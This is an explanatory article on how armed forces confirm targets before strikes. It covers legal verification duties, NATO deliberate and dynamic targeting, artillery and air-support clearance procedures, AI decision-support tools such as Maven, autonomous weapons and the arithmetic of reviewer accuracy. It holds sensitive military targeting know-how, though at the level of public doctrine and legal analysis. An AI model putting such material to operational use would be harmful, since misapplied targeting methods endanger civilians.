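# Human confirmation of targets in fire support and machine-selected strikes

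## What it means to confirm a target

Human confirmation of a target is a person's decision, before anyone uses force, to accept or reject something that another person or a computer program has proposed for attack. Armed forces need this step because the people who fire long-range weapons rarely see what those weapons will hit. An analyst or a drone crew finds the object, a commander approves the attack, and a pilot or gun crew carries it out, sometimes weeks later. The law of armed conflict, the treaties and custom that govern fighting, permits attacks on enemy fighters and military objectives but forbids them on civilians and civilian objects. Confirmation is the last good chance to notice that someone has mistaken a civilian or civilian object for a lawful target.

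Machines took on some of this work long before the current interest in artificial intelligence. The American Phalanx gun, on warships since 1980, searches for, tracks and fires at incoming missiles without an operator's input during the engagement. Aurel Sari observes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a study of the law on checking targets, that militaries have so far used such systems mostly against missiles and aircraft, in places with few civilians. Machine learning now lets software pick out a wider range of targets in more crowded surroundings, where a military object can look much like a civilian one.

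Suppose a drone's camera shows a long vehicle under trees beside a road, with what looks like a rack of tubes on its back, and an analyst has labelled it a rocket launcher. The officer who must approve an attack has several separate things to establish, and can get any one of them wrong while getting the rest right. The officer must check whether there is a vehicle at that position and how old the picture is. The officer must also judge whether the vehicle is a launcher, since the tubes could be drainpipes or the whole thing a decoy, and whether the law allows the force to destroy a launcher of this kind at that place and time. Finally, the officer must consider whether the vehicle a pilot sees in forty minutes will be the one in the picture, because by then the launcher may have driven off and a timber lorry parked in its place.

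### The targeting cycle

Military staffs spread those questions over many people and, where time allows, over many days. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) describes a six-phase cycle that begins with the commander's objectives and ends with an assessment of what the attack achieved. Calling something a target in any of these phases does not make it lawful to attack, and NATO cautions its staffs about this. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018) defines a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that the force is considering for possible action, and NATO's definition is broader still.

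NATO uses deliberate targeting for targets that a staff already knows about and plans to strike on a schedule or on call. In the first step, discovery, analysts locate and identify an object of interest. The staff decides beforehand how accurate and recent the detection data must be, including the permissible error in location and the minimum size of the object. In the next step, target development, analysts build a file on the object's identity, location, function, significance and description, consulting legal advisers as they go. For the suspected launcher, which is still only a candidate target at this stage, the file would record its type, its coordinates, the unit that operates it and what the enemy would lose without it.

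Intelligence staff then check the accuracy of the intelligence behind the file, a step called quality control. Operations staff lead the next step, validation. A board chaired by the force commander or a delegate decides whether the target fits the commander's aims, the relevant international law and the rules of engagement (the orders that set out when troops may use force). Intelligence officers and lawyers support the board, which also considers how credible the sources are. Validated targets go onto a joint target list, or onto a restricted list if there are limits on how or when the force may attack them. A separate no-strike list holds places and objects that law or policy protects.

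Before approval, staff also match a weapon to the target, estimate the harm to nearby civilians and rank the target against others. The commander then approves a prioritized list, which serves as a formal order to the air, land and sea commands to engage the targets on it.

The last check, positive identification, takes place just before an attack, within sight or sensor range of the object. It establishes with reasonable certainty that the object is the valid target. NATO gives it two components, function and location, so the object must match the description in the target file and be at the location recorded there. The means of identification range from a pilot's eyes to equipment that recognizes a radar by its emissions, and they include biometric devices for individual people.

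All this suits a bridge or an ammunition depot, which stay in place. A rocket launcher can fire and leave within minutes, so forces use a faster process called dynamic targeting, whose steps NATO names find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess. In the find step, a sensor picks up the vehicle and the staff decide whether it deserves attention. To fix it, they turn more sensors on it, work out its exact position, make a first estimate of risk and judge how long the opportunity to strike will last. They then track the vehicle continuously to preserve the positive identification and to learn who else comes and goes. The main decision comes in the "target" step, when the staff check the rules of engagement and the estimate of civilian harm, choose a weapon and obtain final approval. They keep watching while the weapon is on its way (engage), use any opening the strike creates (exploit)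 and then examine the result (assess).

Sari points out that the "target" step of dynamic targeting combines into one decision what the deliberate cycle divides between the validation board and the force commander, and that the whole sequence often takes place inside a single cell. American doctrine accepts that staffs may not characterize such targets in the same detail before the strike. The faster process is still the same kind of activity, however, and its aims are no looser. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) reports that the 2026 revision of American air targeting doctrine treats dynamic targeting as a process rather than a type of mission, and adds requirements on limiting civilian harm. When even this faster process is impossible, as in a sudden firefight, NATO uses the term "combat engagement", and the people shooting make the entire decision.

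### The duty to verify

The legal rule behind the procedure is Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under this rule, anyone who plans an attack or decides to launch one must "do everything feasible to verify" three things: its targets are military objectives, they are neither civilian nor under special protection, and nothing else in the Protocol forbids attacking them. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage. The United States has never ratified the Protocol, but the duty to verify targets is also part of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty. A separate rule, proportionality, may still forbid an attack on a genuine launcher if the expected harm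 to civilians around it would be excessive.

States argued over the phrase "those who plan or decide" when they negotiated the treaty. Switzerland and Austria thought it could realistically cover only senior commanders. A wider reading has since prevailed. Britain's military manual extends the responsibility from commanders-in-chief down to single soldiers who open fire on their own initiative, and the test is whether a person has any discretion in how the attack goes ahead. A pilot who is free to turn back therefore carries part of the duty, even when headquarters has already approved the target.

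Article 57 does not specify how to verify a target. Sari divides the duty into four parts: the attacker must gather information about the object, judge how reliable that information is, characterize the object in law, and individuate it, which means establishing that the thing about to be hit is the thing the staff assessed. Only the legal characterization is explicit in the treaty text. Sari derives the other three from the ordinary meaning of "verify", the drafting history, and national manuals. The American law-of-war manual, for instance, lists a review of the information's accuracy and reliability first among the feasible precautions. The Australian lawyer Ian Henderson instead describes two stages, collecting information and assessing it. Sari's division is more useful here because it separates whether this kind of object is a lawful target from whether this is the object that was assessed,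 and software may handle one of those questions much better than the other.

Sari then maps the parts onto NATO's stages. Applied to the vehicle under the trees, the result looks roughly like this:

| Part of the duty | What it involves for the suspected launcher | Deliberate targeting | Dynamic targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Images, intercepted signals, position, movements | Discovery and development | Find and fix |
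| Judging reliability | Age of the image, independence of the sources, chance of a decoy | Quality control | No step of its own |
| Legal characterization | Whether this launcher is a military objective that no rule protects | Validation, with a further check at approval | Target |
| Individuation | Whether the vehicle in the sight is the vehicle in the file | Positive identification | From fix onward, maintained by tracking |

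No single stage fulfils the duty. At validation, a board examines a file in a headquarters with lawyers present, but the strike may follow days or weeks later. The blank in the table's last column also matters. Intelligence staff may have had ample time to test the evidence if the launcher was already in the files, but if it turned up that morning, the people who judge the evidence may well be the people who found it, and they have only minutes.

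### Effort, certainty and the particular object

The duty concerns the attacker's conduct rather than the outcome. An early draft would have required attackers to "ensure" that their targets were military objectives, but the British delegation objected that this imposed an unrealistic, absolute obligation. States instead agreed to require what is feasible, meaning what is practicable in the circumstances at the time, taking into account humanitarian and military considerations. A commander may weigh the danger to troops who would have to go closer to look, or the other demands on a scarce surveillance aircraft. An officer who makes every practicable check may therefore have complied with the rule even if the strike destroys a lorry full of drainpipes. Ignoring an idle drone overhead may break the rule, even if the vehicle turns out to be a launcher.

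Governments disagree about how sure the officer must be that a target is lawful. The commentary of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of armed conflict, says planners must seek more information if they have even slight doubt. Many lawyers dismiss this standard because wartime intelligence is hardly ever complete. Norway allows an attack if the object is more likely than not a lawful target, while France and Spain expect reasonable certainty. Britain presumes that the object is not a lawful target only when there is substantial doubt. The United States expects an honest belief held in good faith and rules out mere speculation. Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for one fixed threshold, and that the certainty required should depend on the military advantage at stake and the risk of misidentification.

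The disagreement extends to NATO's own handbook. NATO instructs its staffs to presume, when in doubt, that an object normally in civilian use is not contributing to military action. The United States entered a reservation, arguing that customary law contains no such presumption and that such a rule might demand more certainty than combat permits. Two allied officers could therefore look at the same blurred image of a vehicle and reach opposite decisions, each in line with national policy.

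There is also little dispute that the duty concerns the particular object. Mobile rocket launchers are military objectives as a class, but that does not establish whether the shape on the screen is a launcher or a lorry. Sari uses an ice-cream van instead of a lorry in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a shorter version of his argument. International judges have also focused on particular targets. The defence of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general whose forces besieged Sarajevo, tried to justify attacks by the character of the zones where they took place. The appeals chamber rejected this and looked at who the victims were in specific incidents. The same principle applies to software. A recognition program's good record on launchers in general is evidence of its reliability, and an officer may reasonably give it weight, but somebody or something still has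 to establish what this vehicle is.

The duty to confirm a target continues after the target is put on a list. The British manual requires staffs to review target lists constantly and gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the formation has moved elsewhere. Norway's manual requires attackers who lose sight of a person to identify that person again. According to NATO, junior commanders keep their own legal responsibilities even when a higher level has validated the target, and an attack should stop if it becomes apparent that the objective is not a military one.

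### When the procedure is right and the target is wrong

That empty headquarters shows a weakness in positive identification. Suppose nobody has updated the file and a pilot is sent to strike the building. The roof matches the photograph and the coordinates match the order. The pilot has picked out the right building, but it is no longer a lawful target. By NATO's definition, positive identification gives reasonable certainty that the object is a valid military objective, but most of the techniques the definition lists rely on physical features. They can establish that this is the building in the file but not what it is used for now, so the pilot will repeat any error the file contains about its use.

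The same gap can arise with people and vehicles. Merel Ekelhof, a scholar of military targeting whom Sari cites, notes that a single intelligence source can sometimes support a formal positive identification without showing whether the object is a lawful military objective. For example, an intercepted signal might place a particular telephone in a particular car without showing who is holding the telephone or whether that person has any part in the fighting. Identification friend or foe, a system in which aircraft and vehicles answer a coded radio query, can identify friends but not enemies, because civilian cars, like enemy vehicles, do not reply. Some lawyers therefore treat military standards of positive identification as policies that help troops apply the law, not as the legal threshold itself.

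The procedure still catches errors, such as a launcher that has driven away or a pilot who is over the wrong village, but it cannot correct a bad legal characterization of the target. Anyone who reads "positively identified" in a strike report should know whether the crew was able to judge the target's legal status or only to check that it was the target they had been assigned.

### Software that proposes and weapons that choose

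Two kinds of technology now take over parts of this work, and public debate often treats them as one. A decision-support system is software that detects, ranks or recommends targets but does not itself apply force. Project Maven, an American programme, applies computer vision to drone video and satellite images and marks objects for human analysts. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, by Renato Wolf, defines these systems as ones that may propose a person as a target but leave the final decision to an operator. This definition does not specify how much the operator must decide, and Sari accepts that in some cases automation may reduce the operator's role to confirming a result the software has already produced.

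An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. It does this by matching what its sensors detect against a stored description called a target profile. Israel's Harpy, a munition that circles over an area, detects radar emissions, compares them with a library of hostile air-defence radars and dives on a match. Its operators need not know beforehand where any radar is. A homing missile that a crew fires at a particular radar is not an autonomous weapon, however advanced its guidance, because a person has already chosen the target. Researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) find that autonomous weapons and decision-support systems both affect the human role in targeting decisions, so software can matter even if it does not fire a weapon itself.

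The person's role can take three forms, and they differ mainly in what happens when the person does nothing.

When a person approves each attack, an arrangement often called "human in the loop", no weapon fires unless that person acts. The officer looking at the suspected launcher can in principle complete all four parts of verification, given enough time and access to more than the program's label. When a person supervises with a veto ("on the loop"), the system attacks unless somebody stops it, so a lost radio link or a moment's inattention lets the strike through. The supervisor must also spot the problem and act on it before the weapon fires.

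Setting limits in advance is a more remote role still. The person chooses the target profile, the area, the duration and the level of confidence that a match must reach, then makes no decision about any single vehicle. They can describe launchers as a class but cannot single out a vehicle that the weapon has not yet found. Sari and the ICRC disagree about whether verification can nevertheless be complete at activation. People call this arrangement "out of the loop", which understates the person's role, since human choices still determine what qualifies as a target. The disputed standard of meaningful human control concerns how much the person must know and be able to do in any of these roles.

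A weapon's label is a poor guide to what a human checked, because the same weapon can be used in different roles. The manufacturer of the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that recognizes targets by camera, says the bomb can home in autonomously or with a human in the loop. It also says the user's policy and rules of engagement determine whether the bomb may attack something else if it cannot find its assigned target.

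People in these roles are there to catch false nominations, which are proposed targets that are not in fact lawful or intended. Automation bias is the tendency to let false nominations through. It can mean following a machine's wrong advice, as when an officer approves the timber lorry as a target because the program labelled it a launcher. It can also mean missing a problem the machine did not flag, such as a school bus beside a real launcher when the program drew no box around the bus. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting a machine's advice when it is right, and it also has victims if the launcher goes on to fire. An officer who turns down half of a program's nominations may be checking them well or may simply distrust the program. An outside observer cannot tell which from the number of rejections without an independent record of how many nominations were false.

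## How fire-support procedures check a target before firing

Gun crews once had to see their targets. In a manual on supporting arms, the U.S. Marine Corps attributes this to the lack of long-range observation and communications, and says such crude methods endangered friendly troops as well as the enemy in Cuba in 1898. Radios, maps and forward observers later let artillery fire over hills. Crews then had to rely on other people's reports of what was on the far side, and armies wrote procedures to make those reports safer to act on.

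Military staffs tend to add a check to a manual after someone has been hurt without it, so manuals are good evidence of which checks armies have found necessary, though weaker evidence of what crews do. Some of the most detailed manuals are closed to the public, including the current edition of *JFIRE* (2023), a pocket guide to coordinating air and artillery attacks near friendly troops. ALSSA, a joint office of the American services, maintains it.

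### One artillery mission

Suppose an observer on a ridge can see the suspected rocket launcher under the trees. In an older manual on observed fire, the U.S. Army describes field artillery as a team of the observer, a fire direction centre and the guns. A fire-support cell, the small staff that coordinates artillery and air attacks for the ground commander, works alongside them.

The observer begins with a call for fire, a radio message that gives, in a fixed order, the observer's call sign and the kind of mission, the target's location, a description of the target, and how the observer wants the guns to engage it. The receiving station repeats each part back so that the observer can catch a wrong digit. If friendly troops are within about 600 metres of the target, the observer must add the words "danger close". The observer is responsible for both identifying and locating the target. The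 description may be as short as "rocket launcher, stationary, under trees", and unless a drone is overhead, the rest of the team will learn nothing more about the object.

To clear fires, staff in the fire-support cell plot the target's location and check whether friendly units, aircraft or restricted areas are in the way, and whether the target lies in a neighbouring unit's area. They also consider whether the rules of engagement allow the attack and whether the target is worth the ammunition. In some units, the cell listens in on the observer's request and its silence counts as consent.

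The fire direction centre chooses the guns, the type of shell and fuze, and the number of rounds. It converts the target's location into a direction, an elevation and a charge (the amount of propellant) for the guns. A second person or computer works out the same figures independently. The gun crew repeat the settings back, and the section chief checks them before firing.

Everyone who handles a fire request after the observer works mostly with numbers. The direction, elevation and charge that would hit a launcher would also hit a timber lorry parked in the same spot, so even a perfect second calculation cannot reveal that the observer mistook one for the other. If the observer asks to adjust fire, the guns begin with single rounds, and the observer corrects them until they fall on the target. This exposes errors in the location or the settings, but it does little to reveal a misidentified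 target, because the observer already believes it is a launcher.

The numerical checks still matter. The U.S. Army's *Special Operational Report*, an old collection of lessons from the field, describes a battery that computed charge 4 for a mission but fired at charge 7 after the double-check and read-back broke down. The shells landed in an American base camp, killing one soldier and wounding 37. The camp's commander assumed that the enemy was attacking. Following an approved procedure, the division's fire-support staff then ordered mortars and artillery to fire on suspected mortar positions that they had cleared beforehand. The clearance was in order, but the staff were responding to an enemy attack that had not happened.

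### What clearance establishes

Clearance of fires establishes whether it is safe to fire on a location, but it relies largely on whoever reported the target to have identified it correctly. A mission can therefore pass every check in the fire-support cell and still be aimed at the wrong target.

White reported in *Clearance of Fires* that most American heavy brigades at the Army's National Training Center in the 1990s had no procedure that ensured positive clearance, and that doctrine did not give them a standard one. Most commonly, the fire-support staff asked the officer running the operations desk, who looked at the situation map. If there was no sticky marker for a friendly unit at the grid reference, the officer declared it clear. A blank spot could mean that no friendly troops were there or that nobody had moved the marker, and it gave no information about what the shells would hit.

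Repeating the same kind of check can still leave a team with the wrong target. In *Is A Mistake Free Sensor-To-Shooter Link Possible?* (2010), a member of a command-post team in Iraq recalls preparing to strike a mosque with a 500-pound bomb from an F-16. The team repeatedly checked the location with the troops on the ground, ran the troops' coordinates through its targeting systems, tried to confirm the building through its sensors, and received clearance. Somebody higher up called off the bomb during the aircraft's final run, and helicopters and ground troops took control of the situation instead. The team then watched the troops clear a different mosque from the one it had confirmed, by this account, a dozen times. The repeated checks had tested whether everyone was using the same coordinates, which they apparently were.

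In The Mighty Ninth's *Artillery Incident Reports*, a set of old reports that the Army circulated as warnings, an artillery officer admits giving permission to fire over some objections. A battery fired two volleys, and some of the shells fell in a refugee camp. The officer cites a radar fix on the location as a major factor. Such radars trace mortar shells back to their source, which is good evidence that somebody fired from roughly that place, but they cannot show who else is living there.

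American doctrine requires forces to acquire and identify a target before they release a weapon. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Fire Support* (2019) defines acquiring a target as detecting, identifying and locating it in enough detail to use weapons effectively. It calls the decision on positive identification crucial to having a valid target, and it advises caution when a thermal image is the only evidence of what an object is. Someone at the observing end usually has to identify the target, and the people who clear the mission receive the result. Combat identification, the process of characterizing what sensors detect, may go no further than labelling an object friend, enemy, neutral or unknown. The benefit of good identification that the publication stresses most is fewer friendly-fire incidents, and a check made mainly for that purpose does little to protect an unarmed lorry driver.

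### Lines and areas on the map

Commanders do much of the clearing before any observer calls for fire, by drawing lines and areas on a shared map. The US military calls these fire support coordination measures. Permissive measures speed up attacks by providing agreement in advance. Restrictive measures require agreement before an attack, to protect people or places.

| Measure | What it does | Who usually sets it |
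|---|---|---|
| Coordinated fire line (permissive) | Beyond it, artillery and other surface weapons may fire within the headquarters' own boundaries without more coordination on the ground, though they still have to coordinate the airspace | Brigade or division commander |
| Fire support coordination line (permissive) | Short of it, aircraft need the land commander's agreement; beyond it, attackers coordinate with the headquarters affected | Land or amphibious force commander |
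| Free-fire area (permissive) | Any weapon may fire into it without more coordination | Division commander or higher |
| Restrictive fire line | Two friendly forces moving towards each other may not fire across it without coordinating | The commander over both forces |
| No-fire area (restrictive) | Nobody may fire into it unless the headquarters approves that mission, or troops under attack from inside it need immediate protection | A unit of any size |

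The Joint Chiefs of Staff state that the fire support coordination line is not a boundary and does not create a free-fire area beyond it, since friendly forces, including special forces, may be operating there. The line may also move often in a fast advance. Staffs therefore send out future lines ahead of time and confirm that everyone has received each change, because a gun battery using an outdated line can be wrong about where it is allowed to fire.

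The Joint Chiefs repeat the same caution for four of the permissive measures, including the coordinated fire line and the free-fire area, that designating one is "not authorization to fire indiscriminately into the area". Attackers must still obey the rules of engagement and the law of war. The repetition suggests that the measures' names don't make this obvious. In a free-fire area, attackers don't need to check whether friendly troops or aircraft are in the way, but they are still fully responsible for establishing what the target is.

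Units do not normally fire across a boundary into a neighbouring unit's area without asking, but a commander may do so against positively identified enemy forces when there is no time to coordinate. The Joint Chiefs advise using weapons whose impact someone can observe. The exception is sensible, since waiting can also get people killed, but a mistaken identification then leads the commander to the wrong target and also removes the call in which the neighbouring unit might have said that the vehicles were its own.

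### Protected places and margins of error

A no-strike list protects a hospital only if the hospital is on it and the people planning the attack consult the right version. Even then, a gun battery may not be able to see the list. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require fire-support staff to turn the no-strike and restricted lists into coordination measures on the map, and warn that civilians near a target may die if they don't.

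In *Beyond Targeting*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) found that American staffs planning air attacks have kept much of their target data in spreadsheets and slides. Different headquarters often revise separate copies because classification rules or poor communications keep them from sharing one. If new information moves a building from the target list to the no-strike list, a planner who follows the procedure correctly but has an old copy of either list may still send an aircraft to bomb the building.

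Even with current lists, the coordinates may be wrong. Target location error is the distance between a target's reported position and its true position. American forces grade it in six categories, from no more than 6 metres to more than 305 metres. If the suspected launcher stands 40 metres from a farmhouse and the location error is 60 metres, the coordinates aren't accurate enough to determine which of them a guided bomb will hit. A contributor to Field Artillery (2000), an Army professional magazine, wanted observers to stop accepting positions read only from a map and to demand laser equipment. Lasers make the position far more accurate, which helps observers single out one of several objects that stand close together, but they don't help an observer who has mistaken a lorry for a launcher.

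Collateral damage estimation is the part of the procedure that deals most directly with civilians. Staff first ask whether they can positively identify the object. They then work out how far the weapon's effects will reach and look for civilians and protected buildings inside that distance. If they find any, they check whether a smaller weapon, a different fuze or another direction of attack would avoid harming them. If some risk remains, they estimate how many civilians the attack would kill or injure, and if that number is high enough, a more senior commander makes the decision.

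Much of this is geometry and blast physics, and it can save lives by leading staff to move an attack to a safer hour or use a smaller bomb. Its weakness is in the first step, because the estimate counts the people around a target but assumes the target itself has been correctly identified. If the staff have mistaken a family's house for a headquarters, the estimate may leave out the people inside, and a house alone in a field will look unusually safe to strike.

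Software may help staff find people they have overlooked. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes Targeting Workbench, a program from the American company Palantir that the U.S. Air Force uses. Its optional AI tools can search unstructured data, such as written reports, for signs of civilians or civilian infrastructure at risk. This account comes mainly from Palantir's own engineers and a demonstration, so it is evidence that the tools are useful but doesn't show that they reduce casualties. The idea is still a good one, because the search can add information that the person nominating the target may not have had.

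### Controlling aircraft near friendly troops

Close air support is an attack by aircraft on an enemy so near friendly troops that each attack has to be coordinated with what those troops are doing. The Joint Staff published its first manual on the subject in 1995. *Less Is More* (Brady, 2021) attributes the revisions through the 2019 edition to changes in technology and in the tactical problems that crews face. The U.S. Marine Corps teaches its officers that the ground commander is responsible for using the aircraft. A specially qualified controller usually gives permission to release weapons, and a soldier who only points a laser at the target does not have that authority.

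The controller sends the pilot a nine-line brief, which includes the target's elevation, description and location and the position of friendly troops. When the Joint Chiefs of Staff first revised the 1995 manual, they required pilots to read back the elevation, the location and any restrictions on the attack, but not the description. This is understandable, because a wrong digit is easy to miss and can be fatal, while pilots rarely mishear a description such as "rocket launcher". A read-back can confirm only that the pilot has received what the controller sent. It could not have saved the friendly troops in Afghanistan in 2001 whose position an American team mistakenly sent to a bomber.

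Controllers use one of three types of terminal attack control:

- **Type 1:** the controller clears each attack separately, and must see both the aircraft and the target.
- **Type 2:** the controller still clears each attack separately, but cannot see the aircraft, the target or either of them, and may depend on a scout, a drone's video or the aircrew for information.
- **Type 3:** the controller clears several attacks at once within stated limits, and the aircrew decide when to attack within those limits.

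Whether the pilot must see the target depends on the method of attack, not the type of control. In what the manuals call a "bomb on target" attack, the pilot has to find the target, or a mark placed on or near it, before attacking. In a "bomb on coordinate" attack, the pilot needs only the position. The Joint Chiefs of Staff revised their guidance on both methods along with the types of control. The method makes a large difference to confirmation, because a pilot who has to find a rocket launcher may report seeing only a lorry, while one who has typed in its coordinates has no reason to look.

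Clearing each attack separately can also add less than it seems to. Brady (2020), in an article based on a real strike against Islamic State, describes an aircrew that found a column of enemy vehicles 40 kilometres from the nearest friendly troops. A controller hundreds of kilometres away still ran the attack by satellite radio under Type 2 control, with single bombs 30 seconds apart. Brady objects to using a procedure designed for close air support where there was no danger of hitting friendly forces.

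The arrangement might still have helped if the controller's headquarters had its own video or intelligence on the convoy. Without either, the controller would have been approving the target with no evidence except the aircrew's description.

### Permission for several attacks in advance

Type 3 control and kill boxes are the closest existing models for letting a weapon choose its own targets, because in both, someone authorizes attacks before every target has been selected.

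Under Type 3 control, the controller might clear two aircraft to attack rocket launchers in one valley for the next twenty minutes, provided the aircraft stay north of the river. The aircrew choose which launcher to attack first and when. The controller does not have to see each launcher but listens on the radio and can stop the attacks.

A kill box is a block of space, defined by an area on the ground and altitude limits above it, in which crews may attack surface targets without asking the commander who set it up or using a terminal attack controller. In a "blue" kill box, aircraft may attack without further coordination with friendly ground forces. In a "purple" one, artillery may also fire into the area, under restrictions that keep its shells away from the aircraft. Ground troops and aircraft that are not taking part must stay out. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define a kill box as a measure,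 not a mission, so setting one up does not order anyone to attack what is inside it.

Much of this would apply to an autonomous weapon, whose users also set its limits in advance. Commanders have decades of experience with such limits, and with keeping friendly troops out of the area. Kill boxes already let commanders authorize several attacks before knowing exactly where each will fall, so a commander who objects to this in principle would have to object to kill boxes as well.

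A crew in a kill box has clearance in advance but still has to identify each target. It must obey the rules of engagement, consider the harm to civilians and hold its fire if it finds a lorry where it expected a launcher. The Joint Chiefs even allow for a single aircrew to perform every step of dynamic targeting, including the decision to engage, but that crew can circle back for another look or ask somebody on the radio about a vehicle that seems odd. An autonomous weapon would have to identify targets with its sensors and target profile. Kill boxes are therefore a good precedent for giving clearance in advance but not for handing identification to a weapon, because their rules leave identification to people.

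### What software already checks

The easiest checks to automate compare one position with another. The US Army and Marine Corps command their artillery with the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS). It compares a target's position with the boundaries, coordination measures and friendly locations in its database and warns the operator of any conflict. It can also help to pick a firing unit. Commanders can decide which kinds of mission a person must review and which may proceed without review. Computers also calculate the guns' settings and can check whether a shell's path crosses airspace that aircraft are using.

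A machine is better than a tired officer looking at sticky markers at checking whether a target is too close to friendly forces or protected sites, but its answer can be wrong if the database is outdated or incomplete. A patrol that moved ten minutes ago may still appear in its old position, and a clinic that nobody has added to the database will not appear. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell operators to understand the delays and limits of the systems that show where friendly forces are.

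A program can supply a distance or an estimated number of casualties, but it cannot judge from a map what the evidence about the vehicle shows or whether the harm to civilians would be excessive.

Software is now starting to help identify targets too. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, lists spotting, identifying, classifying and tracking objects among the tasks that tools in the Maven Smart System, an American decision-support system, can assist. The artillery may receive the result as a position and a label, just as it would from an observer. A fire-support cell that checks the position but accepts the label will be treating the software's report as it has always treated an observer's.

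### What CSET found about faster staffs

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that in 2022 the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, using Maven, did targeting work with 20 people that had taken 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Once a person approves, Maven can automatically send the target data and fire orders to artillery units, and it exchanges information directly with AFATDS. Nobody has to retype the coordinates, which removes a long-standing cause of strikes on the wrong place.

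The comparison is about labour and gives no rate of mistaken targets for either team, so it cannot show whether the 20 people were more or less accurate than the 2,000.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco then consider two other ways such software could help, though nobody has yet built either system in full. The first would keep artillery units supplied with ammunition, since guns that fire faster run out sooner. Units now report their stocks and expected needs up to 72 hours ahead, but the reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. Software could combine them with the fire plan, road conditions and the available lorries, and keep a draft order ready for a commander to approve.

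The second would speed up the planning of air attacks, which takes 72 hours from the commander's guidance to the first day of flying. Staff spend about 24 hours of that developing and ranking targets, and they lock the list 36 hours before the attacks begin. Adding a target after that means moving aircraft, tankers and crews throughout the plan. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco compare the problem to scheduling parcel deliveries. Allocating aircraft now takes 12 to 18 hours, and they think software could cut that to a few hours, including time for people to review the result. They would still have experienced people choose the weapon for each target and plan each mission in detail, because they doubt that AI tools could do either reliably.

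In both cases they found that the main obstacle was getting data about the force's own units, and that writing the software would be easier. A program might find two aircraft that can carry a certain missile and two available pilots, but be unable to check whether the pilots are qualified to use it, because only the squadron keeps that record. Better data would make planning faster and prevent some errors. But nearly all of it describes friendly forces, so it would not help anyone tell the rocket launcher under the trees from a lorry.

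Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that staff may stop checking information themselves because they assume the software has already done it. Commanders who see parts of the process finish in seconds may also cut the time and people available for the parts that need thought. Image classifiers can give wrong answers with high confidence, especially on pictures that differ from those used in training. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also accept that AI could reduce harm to civilians, and expect the outcome to depend on how well forces build the systems and people oversee them.

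They propose a single shared store of data to fix the problem of conflicting spreadsheets, which is plainly an improvement for no-strike lists. However, they do not discuss how sharing one record can make errors harder to notice. When two headquarters hold different records of the same building, somebody may notice the disagreement and ask which is right. That check is lost if the analyst, the planner and the fire-support cell all read the same record, because their agreement is then no evidence that the entry is correct.

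## How much a second check can add

Working out how much a second person's agreement adds takes a little arithmetic, which is the same whether the target came from a human observer or a computer program.

The base rate is the share of all the objects examined that are lawful targets. The hit rate is the share of those targets that a program flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of all other objects that it flags. A commander mostly wants to know what share of the flagged objects are lawful targets, and that depends on all three rates.

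Suppose a hypothetical program examines 1,000 vehicles, of which 100 are rocket launchers that the force may lawfully attack. It nominates 90% of the launchers and 5% of the other 900 vehicles, which makes 90 correct nominations and 45 false ones. Only 67% of the nominations are correct, even with a false-alarm rate of 5%, because other vehicles outnumber launchers nine to one.

A reviewer then goes through the 135 nominations. The result depends on how differently the reviewer treats the correct and the false ones:

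| Review | Correct nominations left | False nominations left | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| Accepts 90% of correct and 20% of false nominations | 81 | 9 | 90% |
| Accepts 90% of both | 81 | 40 or 41 | 67% |
| Rejects a third of the list at random | 60 | 30 | 67% |

The reviewer in the second row also rejects a third of the list, 45 of the 135 nominations, so counting rejections would not distinguish this reviewer from the random one.

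### The odds rule

If a reviewer accepts a share *a* of the correct nominations and a share *b* of the false ones, the ratio of correct to false nominations changes by a factor of *a*/*b*. This gives a simple rule:

odds that an approved target is correct = odds before the review × (true-accept rate ÷ false-accept rate)

In the example, the odds before the review are 90 to 45, or 2 to 1. The careful reviewer multiplies them by 90/20, or 4.5, giving odds of 9 to 1, a 90% probability. A reviewer who accepts 90% of everything multiplies the odds by one, so they stay at 2 to 1.

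Under the same rule, the share of nominations that are correct also depends heavily on the base rate. Suppose the force has already destroyed most of the launchers, and only 10 remain among 1,000 vehicles. The same program now produces 9 correct nominations and about 50 false ones. The same careful reviewer leaves about 8 correct and 10 false, so most of the approved targets are wrong, even though the program and the reviewer are as accurate as before. The share of correct nominations in one campaign or month may therefore be a poor predictor of the share in the next.

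### Skill and caution

Signal detection theory separates how well someone can tell targets from other objects from how willing they are to say yes. A single accuracy figure mixes the two. According to Hanover College's *Signal Detection Theory*, one of the theory's first applications to human perception was to radar operators in the Second World War. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) point out in *Fuzzy signal detection theory* that the theory can describe a person, a machine or the two working together. It can therefore be used to compare them directly.

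Each vehicle can be given a score for how much it looks like a launcher. Launchers score higher on average than other vehicles, but the two bell-shaped distributions overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between their averages, measured in standard deviations. The threshold is the score above which a vehicle counts as a launcher. The program in the example has a sensitivity of about 2.9, and the careful reviewer about 2.1. The reviewer who accepts 90% of everything, launcher or not, has a sensitivity of zero.

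More caution makes a reviewer stricter but no better at telling correct nominations from false ones. If the careful reviewer accepted only 5% of false nominations, with the same skill they would accept only about 68% of correct ones. About two false nominations would get through instead of nine, but the reviewer would reject 29 launchers instead of 9. Some of those launchers will fire again, and their rockets will kill people. Reducing both kinds of error at once requires more skill or better evidence.

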